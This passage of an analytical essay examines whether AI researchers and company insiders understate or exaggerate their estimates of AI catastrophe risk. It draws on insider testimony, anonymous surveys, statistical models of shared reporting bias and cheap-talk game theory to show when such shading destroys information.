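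Others rejected the warning itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed it as a "doom loop", and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. They were disputing whether the fear is justified, not whether insiders state it honestly. Still, a reaction like Michael's shows why someone who deals with officials might want to sound sensible.

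### Exaggeration for profit

Critics of the AI companies suspect the opposite kind of dishonesty. Axios reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions sceptics who see talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. Fortune (2025) attributes to figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, the accusation that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie".

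AI companies have a financial motive to overstate the risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Investors might well conclude that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity is powerful enough to make money. Strict rules could also keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply.

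But frightening people is a risky way to sell shares. Within days of Coxon's post, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's share sale must be paused until someone could investigate the claims. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development. A company that inflated its estimates for profit would have to expect investors' enthusiasm to outweigh reactions like these. It might expect that, but a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it, and the critics have not produced a private estimate lower than the public one.

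The companies' behaviour doesn't reveal much about their beliefs either. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement criticising Anthropic because it warns about self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first". The company may not believe its own warnings, but Coxon suggests instead that people there understand the danger and carry on because they expect any competitor to be less careful. Someone who reasons this way could keep building whether they put the risk at 1% or 30%, so one can't infer their estimate from what they build.

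Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it hard to dismiss his post as marketing for Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise their price. He also had a non-financial motive, since he was urging other researchers to call for different conditions. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said about the danger, but much weaker evidence that he was right about what his colleagues believed.

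Experts could be both exaggerating AI risk and playing it down. One executive might exaggerate the danger to investors while another plays it down to reporters, and the same person might do both on different days. The two kinds of shading would partly cancel in an average, so an average close to the truth would not prove that the individual reports were honest.

### Anonymous answers and public estimates

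Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran the 2021 poll with the 30% median and published the answers without names. His other question, about a drastically worse future caused by too little technical safety research, had a median answer of 20%. A reader compared these results with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public statements by individuals at the same organisations, and found that the poll ranked roughly fourth highest. This is what one would expect if people lowered their estimates in public. Bensinger suggested they might do so because someone who calls a risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a doomsday prophet.

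The same reader pointed out that if anonymity had raised the numbers, other anonymous surveys should have been high too. But three of them had notably lower results than Bensinger's on somewhat similar questions: a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, an early AI Impacts survey, and the 75-person survey discussed in the previous section. The earlier estimates also covered different events and periods, and many came from different people. Optimists may be more willing to publish a number, which would make public estimates lower on average than anonymous ones even if nobody misreported.

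Bensinger's poll is more useful as a check on private impressions. Years of conversations had convinced him that researchers were more worried than their public estimates suggested. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastically worse future caused by unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. When he asked a similar question in 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who reported doing such work at those organisations did so. Opinion may have shifted, but Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. Coxon, Soares, and Leahy and Gabe also rely on what people told them privately, and they could be making the same mistake. People confide most readily in those they expect to agree, so a worried listener is likely to hear from an unusually worried group.

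One participant in the discussion of the poll recalled two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers. Afterwards, they noticed that they had given uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within about ten years. They had not done this on purpose, so it wasn't shading, but it would have misled the listeners just as much. The same person had felt awkward about answering 65% in a 2020 survey, whose questions they remembered as much like Bensinger's, because they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave 65% anyway, and believed that the survey was anonymous. This suggests that social pressure can lower the estimates people give in conversation and that anonymity may reduce this effect. However, it is one person's recollection, and the estimates that fell in conversation were about when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous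 it will be.

### Asking the same person twice

Judging by the testimony, some insiders probably omit their worst fears or soften their language, usually to sound less worried. It is much less certain that they also misstate probabilities, and the size of any shading is unknown, because none of these accounts includes both a public and an anonymous estimate from the same person for the same event.

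An experiment could collect such pairs by asking each expert the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under her name. The researchers would subtract the log-odds of the anonymous answer from those of the public one, so an expert who wrote 20% anonymously and 8% publicly would score about −1.06. The average score would estimate the *shared offset*, the shading common to all respondents, which averaging does not remove. A negative average would support Coxon's picture, and a positive one would support the critics who suspect hype. The spread of the scores would show whether a few people shade heavily or nearly everyone shades a little.

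In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) found that concern for their image led college students to report different attitudes on sensitive social and political issues in public than in private, and that their public statements were less informative. The size of that effect may not carry over to AI researchers reporting probabilities, but similar methods could be used to compare their public and private estimates.

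Experts who give both a public and an anonymous estimate within an hour will remember their first number and repeat it. If they wait two months between answers, their beliefs may change, as some presumably did in September 2026. The researchers could therefore have a second group answer anonymously both times, and subtract that group's average change. They should also randomize whether the first group answers the public or the anonymous question first. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, about 63 experts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of −0.5, which would turn 10% into 6.3%.

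Experts would have to trust that a survey was anonymous, and they may not if someone has to match their answers to their published estimates. Estimating the average amount of shading doesn't require matching, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. An organiser could invite fifty experts who have already published an estimate, collect unsigned answers to exactly the same question, and compare the two averages in log-odds. This only works if nearly everyone takes part, since those who shade most have the most reason to decline. The published estimates would also have to be recent.

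This test can measure how far reputation and social pressure move an expert's estimate, but even a perfect version would miss shading that persists in anonymous answers. An expert who overstates the risk to win support for regulation has the same reason to overstate it in an anonymous survey that newspapers will report. Her public and anonymous answers would match, so the test would find no shading.

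## When does shading destroy information instead of shifting the number?

How much an aggregate suffers from shading depends less on how far experts shade than on how well readers know it. A simple model makes this exact. On the log-odds scale, each expert's answer is

report = truth + individual error − shared offset − individual offset.

The truth here means the probability that the experts' combined evidence supports. An expert's individual error is the difference between that probability and what she sincerely believes. Her shading is the shared offset, which respondents generally take off, plus an individual offset, which is whatever she takes off beyond that (negative if she takes off less). Suppose the truth is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. An expert who errs upwards by 0.81 believes 20%. If the shared offset is 0.7 and her individual offset is 0.3, she reports 8.4%.

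For now, I assume that experts' individual errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If the true risk is 5%, about two-thirds of experts would then believe it is between 1% and 19%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI risk.

### Offsets that a reader can remove

If a reader knows that everyone shades their log-odds down by exactly 1, she can add 1 to the average and lose no information. With 1,000 respondents, the corrected average has an error variance of 2.25/1,000, the same as if they had all been honest.

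She has to correct the answers before averaging them if they are percentages. Suppose two experts believe 2% and 50%, a mean of 26%. If both lower their log-odds by 1, they report 0.75% and 27%, a mean of 13.8%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of that mean gives 30%, which is too high. Correcting each answer first gives the right mean, but she needs the individual answers to do that. A median can be corrected afterward, because shading by a constant leaves the experts in the same order.

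Now suppose experts shade by different amounts. The reader still knows that the average offset is 1, but individual offsets vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7. She can no longer work out what any particular expert believes. Over the whole sample, though, the differences in shading cancel out, as honest errors do. The error variance of the corrected mean is (2.25 + 0.49)/1,000, so the 1,000 respondents are as informative as 821 honest ones, a small loss given that everyone misreports.

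### An offset that nobody knows

The result is very different if the same 0.7 describes the reader's uncertainty about the shared offset. She has a best guess, and corrects for it, but the guess is typically out by about 0.7, a factor of two in the odds. Whatever error she makes applies to every respondent at once. The error variance of the mean is now

0.49 + 2.25/1,000 = 0.492.

A sample of *n* honest experts has an error variance of 2.25/*n*, which equals 0.492 when *n* is about 4.6. The survey of 1,000 is therefore less accurate than a survey of five honest experts. Adding respondents reduces only the second term, which is already tiny.

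| Respondents | Honest equivalent if offsets vary independently around a known mean | Honest equivalent if one shared offset is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 82 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 821 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 8,212 | 4.6 |

If the corrected mean is 5%, a reader who considers only sampling error will put the truth between 4.6% and 5.5% with 95% confidence. Allowing for the unknown offset widens the interval to between 1.3% and 17%. She could not tell from the answers that the first interval is too narrow, because subtracting the same amount from every answer leaves their spread unchanged. She can narrow the wider interval only by learning more about the offset. If a comparison of public and anonymous estimates halved her uncertainty about the offset, to 0.35, the same 1,000 answers would give her as much information as 18 honest ones.

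Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are related is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on that number tend to be "remarkably low". When every pair of experts has the same error correlation ρ, the bound is 1/ρ, a result that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives for its own measure of accuracy. In the example, the unknown offset gives any two reports a correlation of 0.49/2.74, or 0.18, which limits the survey's value to that of 5.6 experts who shade independently. These are equivalent to only 4.6 honest experts, because each honest expert is more accurate. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little one more correlated expert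 usually adds.

Shading is only one source of such correlation. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the quarterly forecasts that American professional forecasters have submitted since 1968. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated the correlation between forecasters' errors at 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of forecasters is equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones for growth, or 1.7 for inflation, and most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five to ten people. Economic forecasters use much the same information, so they can make similar errors without anyone misreporting.

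AI experts also read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues, so it is too generous to assume that their honest errors are independent. Suppose that these errors share a common part, also with a standard deviation of 0.7. A survey of a thousand honest respondents would then have an error variance of about 0.49, and the unknown shading would raise it to about 0.98. Shading would halve the survey's precision instead of destroying nearly all of it. The figure of 4.6 describes the loss from shading only if an honest survey would have been almost perfect.

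Election polls show how large a shared error can be in practice, because they can be checked against the result. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, analysed 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level elections in the United States. Their model is close to the one above. On the log-odds scale, a poll's expected result is the election result plus an error common to all polls of that election, and the poll's actual result varies randomly around that expectation. The common error averaged about 2 percentage points in absolute value. Total error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most reported margins of error implied. The errors centred on zero across all the elections, so applying the same correction to every election would not have helped. Someone reading the polls for one Senate race could therefore know that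 they probably shared an error without knowing its direction.

Applying the factor of two to AI surveys would be a mistake. In a discussion of the study under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a reader objected that bias does not usually depend on sample size, and Andrew Gelman, one of the study's authors, agreed that doubling the margin of error is not a general rule. In the example with 1,000 experts, the true standard error is about fifteen times the one computed from sampling alone. This ratio increases with sample size because the calculated margin shrinks while the shared error does not.

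*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case more extreme than the example. A survey asked American Facebook users whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine and collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed much closer to the official figures. Much of the Facebook survey's error came from who answered, and respondents need not have been dishonest. But a bias in who answers has the same effect on an average as a shared offset.

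### Pooling

An offset, even an unknown one, shifts a worried expert's estimate and a relaxed expert's estimate by the same amount, so it preserves the difference between them. Pooling, in which experts with different beliefs give the same answer, removes that difference. Suppose everyone who believes the risk is between 5% and 30% says 5%, and everyone else answers honestly. An expert who believes 5% has not shaded at all, while one who believes 30% has shaded by 2.1 in log-odds, so no single correction can recover both beliefs.

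If such a group's median report is 5%, its median belief lies somewhere from 5% to 30%, a range over which the odds vary by a factor of eight. At least half of the group reported 5% or more and must believe at least 5%, while at least half reported 5% or less and must believe at most 30%. The median report is therefore informative to a reader who thought the median belief might be 60% or 0.1%, but not to one who was already sure it lay between 5% and 30%, even if a million more people answered and the median stayed at 5%.

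The individual answers can still contain information that the median leaves out. Suppose two groups have median beliefs of 8% and 20%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 around its median. Both will publish a median of 5%, and in both about 49% of respondents will give exactly that answer. But 14% of the first group will report more than 30%, compared with 36% of the second. Someone who sees all the answers, and knows that people outside the pool are honest, can therefore tell the groups apart. If the pool widened to include everyone, that evidence would disappear too.

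Some of AI Impacts' respondents may have pooled in this way, but they cannot all have done so, because their median answer about losing control of AI was 10%.

### When only some respondents shade

Suppose a fraction *f* of respondents, chosen without regard to their beliefs, shade their log-odds down by 1 and the rest are honest. The average log-odds then falls by *f*. A reader who knows that a quarter of respondents shade can add 0.25 to the average and lose almost no information, even if she can't tell which respondents shaded. If she doesn't know the fraction, she again faces an unknown shared offset. If she considers every fraction from none to all equally likely, the offset has a variance of 1/12, and even a very large sample is no more informative than 27 honest respondents.

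The median offers little protection against moderate shading, although people often recommend it because it resists extreme answers. If a quarter of respondents shade their log-odds down by 1, the mean log-odds falls by 0.25 and the median by 0.24. The median does better than the mean when the false answers are extreme. Suppose the truth is 10% and a fifth of respondents say 0.01% whatever they believe. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 2.7%, whereas the median is 6.4%. But once more than half of respondents say 0.01%, the median drops to 0.01% too.

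A reader who can estimate the maximum share of respondents who shaded their answers can set bounds on the median belief. If at most 10% shaded, all of them downwards, the median belief lies between the published median and the 60th percentile of the answers. These bounds are narrow when many different answers lie close to the median, and wide when answers cluster at a few values. Answers to AI Impacts' question about extinction cluster so heavily at 5% and 10% that if only 4% of respondents had believed 10% but said 5%, they would have halved the median while lowering the mean by just 0.2 percentage points. The mean is therefore safer than the median for this kind of misreporting on data this clustered, although the median is safer when a few people say 99% for effect.

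### Uncertainty about motives

Thinking harder about what the experts want may not be enough to remove the unknown offset. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia showed why in 2000, using a model of company earnings that *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out step by step. In the model, a manager observes her firm's earnings, which are a noisy guide to its value, and publishes a report that may be biased. Investors then set the share price at what they expect the firm to be worth, given the report.

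The manager gains *x* for every unit by which the price rises. This *x* can be negative, for instance if she is about to buy shares and wants a low price. Adding a bias *b* to the report costs her *cb*²/2, so large lies cost her disproportionately more than small ones. If investors raise the price by β for every unit of reported earnings, another unit of bias gains her β*x* and costs her *cb*. She chooses the bias that makes these equal, *b* = β*x*/*c*.

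When investors know *x*, they can make the same calculation and subtract the bias. The manager still biases her report, since investors would take an honest one for a biased one and mark it down, but nobody is misled and the price contains as much information as if she had been honest. When only she knows *x*, they can subtract only the average bias. The rest looks like noise, and they respond by giving the report less weight:

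β = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_n² + (β/*c*)²σ_x²).

Here σ_v² is investors' initial uncertainty about the firm's value, σ_n² is the noise in earnings, and σ_x² is investors' uncertainty about the manager's motive. β appears on both sides because how much investors trust the report and how much the manager lies affect each other. If the noise in earnings is zero and the other variances and *c* are 1, the equation becomes β³ + β = 1, so β is about 0.68. In this model, β is also the share of investors' initial uncertainty that the report removes. If investors knew the manager's motive in this example, the report would remove all of it.

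The investors in this model know how managers behave and draw the right conclusion from every report, yet a third of their uncertainty remains. More remains as the penalty for lying shrinks. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, β falls from 0.68 to 0.2, and four-fifths of the uncertainty remains. An expert who misstates her estimate of AI risk in an anonymous survey may face no penalty except slight guilt.

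The parallel is close for a single expert. The people who took Evan Hubinger's warning for a gaffe and those who took it for marketing disagreed about whether he had any motive to bias his number, let alone how strong that motive was. For a survey, it matters whether a reader is uncertain about individual respondents or about the group. If some respondents want to frighten legislators and others want to calm them, and a reader knows the balance between them, the effects of their motives average out like the independent offsets above. But as long as Jacob Coxon and the critics who suspect hype disagree about senior people at AI companies, a reader doesn't even know whether the offset those people share is up or down.

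*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) generalises the point. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can depart from it. An expert's natural action is the number she would state with nothing at stake. As the stakes rise, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions, so a high number is increasingly a sign that an expert is willing to exaggerate rather than that she is worried. Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see what people do can leave the existing observers less well informed. By the same reasoning, a survey that only researchers read could become less useful to them once newspapers started to quote it.

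Shading destroys information when experts respond to the stakes differently. If they all responded in the same known way, readers could subtract the response. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) adds that a decision-maker can recover some of the lost accuracy by promising to react less to the data than would seem best once it has arrived. In one illustration, a naive rule moves the decision by one unit for each unit change in the data. A rule that correctly allows for manipulation moves it by 0.7, and the best rule to commit to in advance might move it by only 0.6, because people then have less reason to manipulate. A legislature would find such a promise hard to keep, because once it had received a more honest estimate, it would be tempted to give it full weight.

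### Trends and changes in candour

An unknown offset does less damage to comparisons over time than to estimates of the level in any one year. If respondents shade by the same amount in two surveys, subtracting one average from the other removes the offset. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, the change in average log-odds then has a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.70 for the level in either year.

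She should, however, measure the change in log-odds. If everyone shades their report down by 1 in log-odds, a rise in beliefs from 10% to 20% still appears in the reports as a rise of 0.81 in log-odds, but the rise in percentage points shrinks from 10 to 4.5.

All this depends on the offset staying constant. Suppose beliefs remain at 10% but experts become more candid, and the shared offset falls from 1 to 0.5. Reports rise from 3.9% to 6.3%, so researchers appear more worried. A change in candor can also hide a change in belief. AI Impacts' median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, which could mean that the typical belief stayed the same, or that experts became both more worried and more guarded. If the correlation between two years' offsets is below one half, not knowing the offsets makes the estimated change in belief less reliable than the estimated level in either year.

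The vaccine surveys did not get even the changes right. Bradley and colleagues report that the Facebook survey was a few percentage points too high in January 2021 but 17 points too high by mid-May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues likewise allow the polls' shared error to change in their model as election day approaches.

Candour is most likely to change when a subject becomes less embarrassing or more political. Researchers who study sexual behaviour have long faced this problem. *Historical Trends in Sexual Activity and Sexual Health in France (1992–2023)* cautions that some of the changes it reports may reflect a society more open about practices it used to stigmatise. The public warnings of September 2026 may likewise have made experts more open about AI risk. If a 2027 survey finds higher numbers, the rise might reflect new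 evidence about the danger or old beliefs that have become easier to state.

In *Consistency in reporting sensitive sexual behaviours in Britain*, Prah, Copas and colleagues (2013) tried to separate changes in behaviour from changes in reporting by comparing national surveys from 1999–2001 and 2010–2012. They took people born between 1956 and 1983, who could have been in either survey, and looked only at events from before 1999. Those events could not have changed between the surveys, so a difference in the answers would point to a change in candour, in memory or in who took part. Among men, 4.3% reported same-sex intercourse before 1999 in the earlier survey and 4.2% in the later one, although attitudes to same-sex relationships had become markedly more tolerant. Women's answers shifted on a few questions. The team concluded that the changes in behaviour found by the wider study were largely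 real. A similar comparison of the 1990–1991 and 1999–2001 surveys had found that people were more willing in the later one to report same-sex behaviour and early first intercourse.

An AI survey could copy the method by asking experts what probability they privately held in 2023 and comparing the answers with the same group's reports from that year. If the remembered beliefs were higher than the reports, the group had probably been shading down. But people remember past beliefs much less reliably than past events, and an expert who has become more worried since 2023 may misremember having been that worried then. A better version would have experts write down their private estimates now, seal them, and release them years later, once disclosure is harmless.

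## What can be learned from an expert who wants to influence policy?

An expert who wants to influence policy decides how far to shade her report based on how she expects legislators to interpret it, and legislators who know what she wants will interpret it with that in mind. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this situation, which can be applied to AI as follows.

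An expert advises a legislator who must decide how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a complete halt). Let θ be the strictness he would choose if he knew her belief. She knows θ, while he initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She sends him a cheap-talk message, and then he chooses a strictness *a*. His loss is (*a* − θ)² and hers is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so she wants rules stricter than θ by *b*, her bias. Both know *b*.

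An expert is biased in this sense if she and the legislator she advises would want different policies even when they agree on the facts. If she puts the risk at 30% and he would have guessed 5%, she has no bias as long as they would agree on policy once he knew what she knows. She is biased if, at a risk of 10%, she wants a halt and he would want only safety audits. An expert who owns shares in an AI company might have a negative *b*.

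### Why precise reports fail

Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the legislator takes reports at face value. An expert whose θ is 0.30 will say 0.35 and get the policy she wants. If he realizes this and subtracts 0.05, she will say 0.40, and if he subtracts 0.10, she will say 0.45. Any rule that lets the legislator work out θ exactly also lets the expert pass for someone whose θ is 0.05 higher, so exact reporting can't be an equilibrium.

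Vaguer messages can convey information because they make small exaggerations impossible. Wolitzky (2024) illustrates this in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, using a case where θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If *b* is 3/16 and θ is 0, an expert will claim 1/4, because that misses her ideal policy by 1/16 and the truth would miss it by 3/16. If *b* is only 1/16, she tells the truth, because it falls short of her ideal by 1/16 and claiming 1/4 would overshoot it by 3/16.

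When θ can take any value, the expert can create similar gaps by giving the same message for a range of values. Sobel and Crawford proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium takes this form, with a limited number of ranges. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

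### Low, medium and high

The width of the ranges follows from one condition. A legislator who learns only that θ lies in some range will choose the midpoint. Take an expert whose θ falls exactly on the boundary between a lower range of width *L* and an upper range of width *U*. She must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise experts just to one side of the boundary would switch. The lower message gets her a policy *L*/2 below the boundary, the upper one a policy *U*/2 above it, and her ideal is *b* above it. The two policies are equally far from her ideal if

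*L*/2 + *b* = *U*/2 − *b*, or *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.05, three ranges have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. These add up to 1 when *w* is 0.133, which puts the cut-points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges won't fit, because their widths would add up to at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Even two ranges won't fit once 4*b* reaches 1, so an expert with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey nothing.

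| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cut-points | Share of the legislator's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

(Uncertainty here means the variance of θ.)

An expert with a bias of 0.05 can thus credibly say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the legislator will respond with a strictness of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. She may give percentages, but if 31% and 34% both fall under "medium", he should treat them alike. The labels are arbitrary, so she could say 5%, 20% and 60%, or use three colours, as long as he knows which range each one stands for.

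Her "low" is much more precise than her "high", which covers more than half the scale. The legislator can trust "low" because she is admitting that the evidence doesn't support the strict rules she wants. For an expert who wants rules that are laxer by 0.05, the cut-points are 0.533 and 0.867, and "high" is the most precise message. An executive who opposes regulation but still calls the danger high therefore tells a legislator more than a campaigner who says the same.

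The expert doesn't gain from her bias. The legislator allows for it, so the average policy is 0.5, the same as if she were honest. Her bias only leaves him less informed, which hurts her too. Her average loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she could commit to telling the truth. But the legislator knows she will be tempted to exaggerate once she has seen the evidence.

### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

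If the legislator ignores everything the expert says, she has no reason to make her words depend on what she believes, and if they don't, he is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing, so its existence can't be evidence that a particular survey is worthless. With a bias of 0.05, the model has equilibria with one, two and three messages, and predicting which will occur requires further assumptions.

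Before the expert sees the evidence, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this an unconvincing reason to expect people to settle on it, since an expert who has already seen the evidence may prefer babbling. For instance, an expert with θ = 0.45 wants a policy of 0.5, which is exactly what babbling gives her. Chen, Kartik and Sobel instead ask whether the least worried expert would rather prove that she is the least worried, if she could.

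With a bias of 0.05, an expert whose θ is 0 wants a policy of 0.05, and proving her belief would get her 0. Babbling gets her 0.5 and the two-message equilibrium gets her 0.2, so she would rather prove her belief in both cases. She might say, "I want strict rules, and even I see no danger", and a sensible legislator would probably believe her. The three-message equilibrium gets her 0.067, which she prefers to the result of proof, so there she has no reason to say this. Chen and colleagues also show that a small chance of honest experts and credulous readers, or a slight penalty for lying, favours the same equilibrium, provided that higher beliefs never lead to lower reports and higher reports never lead to weaker responses. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a similar restriction, players who keep adjusting to one another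 end up in this equilibrium.

Laboratory subjects convey even more than this. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, showed a sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each equally likely. The sender messaged a receiver, who then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the sender's number, and the sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a set amount. The larger that amount, the less informative the messages were, as the theory predicts. When it was 4, only babbling was possible in theory, but messages still carried information. When senders claimed to have seen a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and it was a 1 in 44% of cases. A receiver who knew the claim was inflated could therefore guess better than one who ignored the claim. Messages showed no clear drift towards babbling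 over a session of 31 rounds.

In an experiment by Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), reported in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, most senders who told the truth about private information did so because they thought it would pay best, given how they expected the receiver to react, rather than because they disliked lying. Subjects played in teams of two, and the advice they gave their partners revealed their reasoning. Their honesty in a separate task without a receiver did little to predict their honesty in the game. If AI experts are honest for similarly strategic reasons, they may become less so as they learn how officials and journalists respond to their numbers.

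### Costly lies and credulous readers

A strong enough dislike of lying would nevertheless make a big difference. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) gives the expert an extra loss of *k*(*m* − θ)² when she reports *m* and the truth is θ. The loss might come from guilt, the effort of making a false number look plausible, or the risk of exposure. In equilibrium, she exaggerates until the extra loss from exaggerating slightly more would equal the gain.

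Suppose the expert's bias is 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and *k* is 0.5, so that a misreport bothers her half as much as a policy that misses her ideal by the same distance. By Kartik's formulas, an expert whose θ is 0.20 reports 0.53, and one whose θ is 0.40 reports 0.80. The legislator can decode both reports exactly, but he can't tell apart the experts whose θ is above 0.46, because they all report 1. The reports still remove 84% of his uncertainty. With a bias of 0.05 and the same *k*, most experts exaggerate by about 0.10, and only those whose θ is above 0.88 report 1.

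Like the manager who biased her earnings report, the expert can't safely stop exaggerating, because the legislator would read an honest report of 0.20 as a θ of 0.04. Pooling at the top of the scale is just as hard to avoid, because each expert must claim more than her slightly less worried colleagues to distinguish herself from them, and eventually the scale runs out. A larger penalty for lying shrinks the pool, but Kartik proves that some pooling remains as long as the scale has an end and the most worried expert's penalty is smallest when she tells the truth.

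Credulous readers have a similar effect, even if lying costs nothing. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an expert who addresses a crowd and cares about its average response. A fraction *q* of the crowd believes whatever she says, and everyone else decodes it. She wants the average response to be θ + *b*, so she chooses *m* to satisfy

*qm* + (1 − *q*)θ = θ + *b*, which gives *m* = θ + *b*/*q*.

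Sophisticated readers subtract the exaggeration, *b*/*q*, and learn the truth. Credulous readers end up more alarmed than even the expert wants, but the average belief across all readers is exactly what she wanted. When fewer readers are credulous, she exaggerates more, because she can move the average only by influencing that smaller group.

The formula needs a scale with no upper limit, so it applies to log-odds rather than probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. On the log-odds scale, the expert can exaggerate by the same amount whatever she believes. Suppose a quarter of her readers are credulous and she wants the average reader's log-odds to be 0.25 above her own. She will then add 1 to her own log-odds, turning a belief of 10% into a report of 23%. Constant shading of this kind was assumed earlier for convenience, but here it follows from her aims. If only 5% of readers were credulous,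 she would have to report 94% for the same belief, and even credulous readers might begin to doubt her.

In practice the scale does have ends, especially when people answer in whole percentages. An expert who believes 5% can raise her answer by 7.5 in log-odds before she reaches 99%, but can lower it by only 1.7 before she reaches 1%. Most of the survey medians described earlier are low, so experts who understate the risk will reach the end of the scale sooner than those who exaggerate it. A cluster of answers at 0% or 1% could therefore reflect a wider range of beliefs than a similar cluster at 20%, although respondents who can enter 0.01% have more room to go lower.

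### Do AI experts fit the model?

Many AI experts evidently mind lying. In the dispute that Connor Leahy and Gabe started, the accused were said to avoid outright lies but leave things out. This would make *k* large for a false number and close to zero for silence or a vague phrase. Kartik extends his model to such cases, assuming that experts always want to seem as worried as possible. He finds an equilibrium in which readers interpret a vague claim sceptically, as if the expert had named the lowest value consistent with it, so experts gain nothing by being vague. Sceptical readers would treat Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" as 10% if they were sure he wanted to raise the alarm, and as close to 100% if they were sure he wanted to calm people. Since readers disagree about his motive, they can't rely on either interpretation.

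AI experts also differ in what they consider an honest answer. Geoffrey Hinton can give his own impression or the lower number he reaches after deferring to others, and Paul Christiano's two estimates cover different outcomes. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models experts who each have a private standard for a faithful report and are penalized for departing from it. In one of its equilibria, even a very small penalty brings readers close to full knowledge, because experts exaggerate so much that differences between their private standards hardly matter by comparison. With no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. Experts can't exaggerate that much on a scale from 0% to 100%, and Bertomeu finds that pooling, in which experts with different beliefs give the same report, can remain at the ends of such a scale.

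Sobel and Crawford's legislator knows the expert's bias, but real legislators often don't. The previous section showed that uncertainty about motives can destroy information, but it can also help when a known bias would make the expert's message uninformative. Suppose the legislator knows only that *b* is either +0.25 or −0.25, with equal probability. If he knew which, he would learn nothing from the expert. Since he doesn't, there is an equilibrium in which an expert who wants stricter rules says "high" when θ is above 0.25, and one who wants laxer rules says "high" when θ is above 0.75. Otherwise, each says "low". The legislator responds to "high" with a strictness of 0.69 and to "low" with 0.31, and the message removes 42% of his uncertainty. In this example, requiring experts to declare their interests would leave him worse informed.

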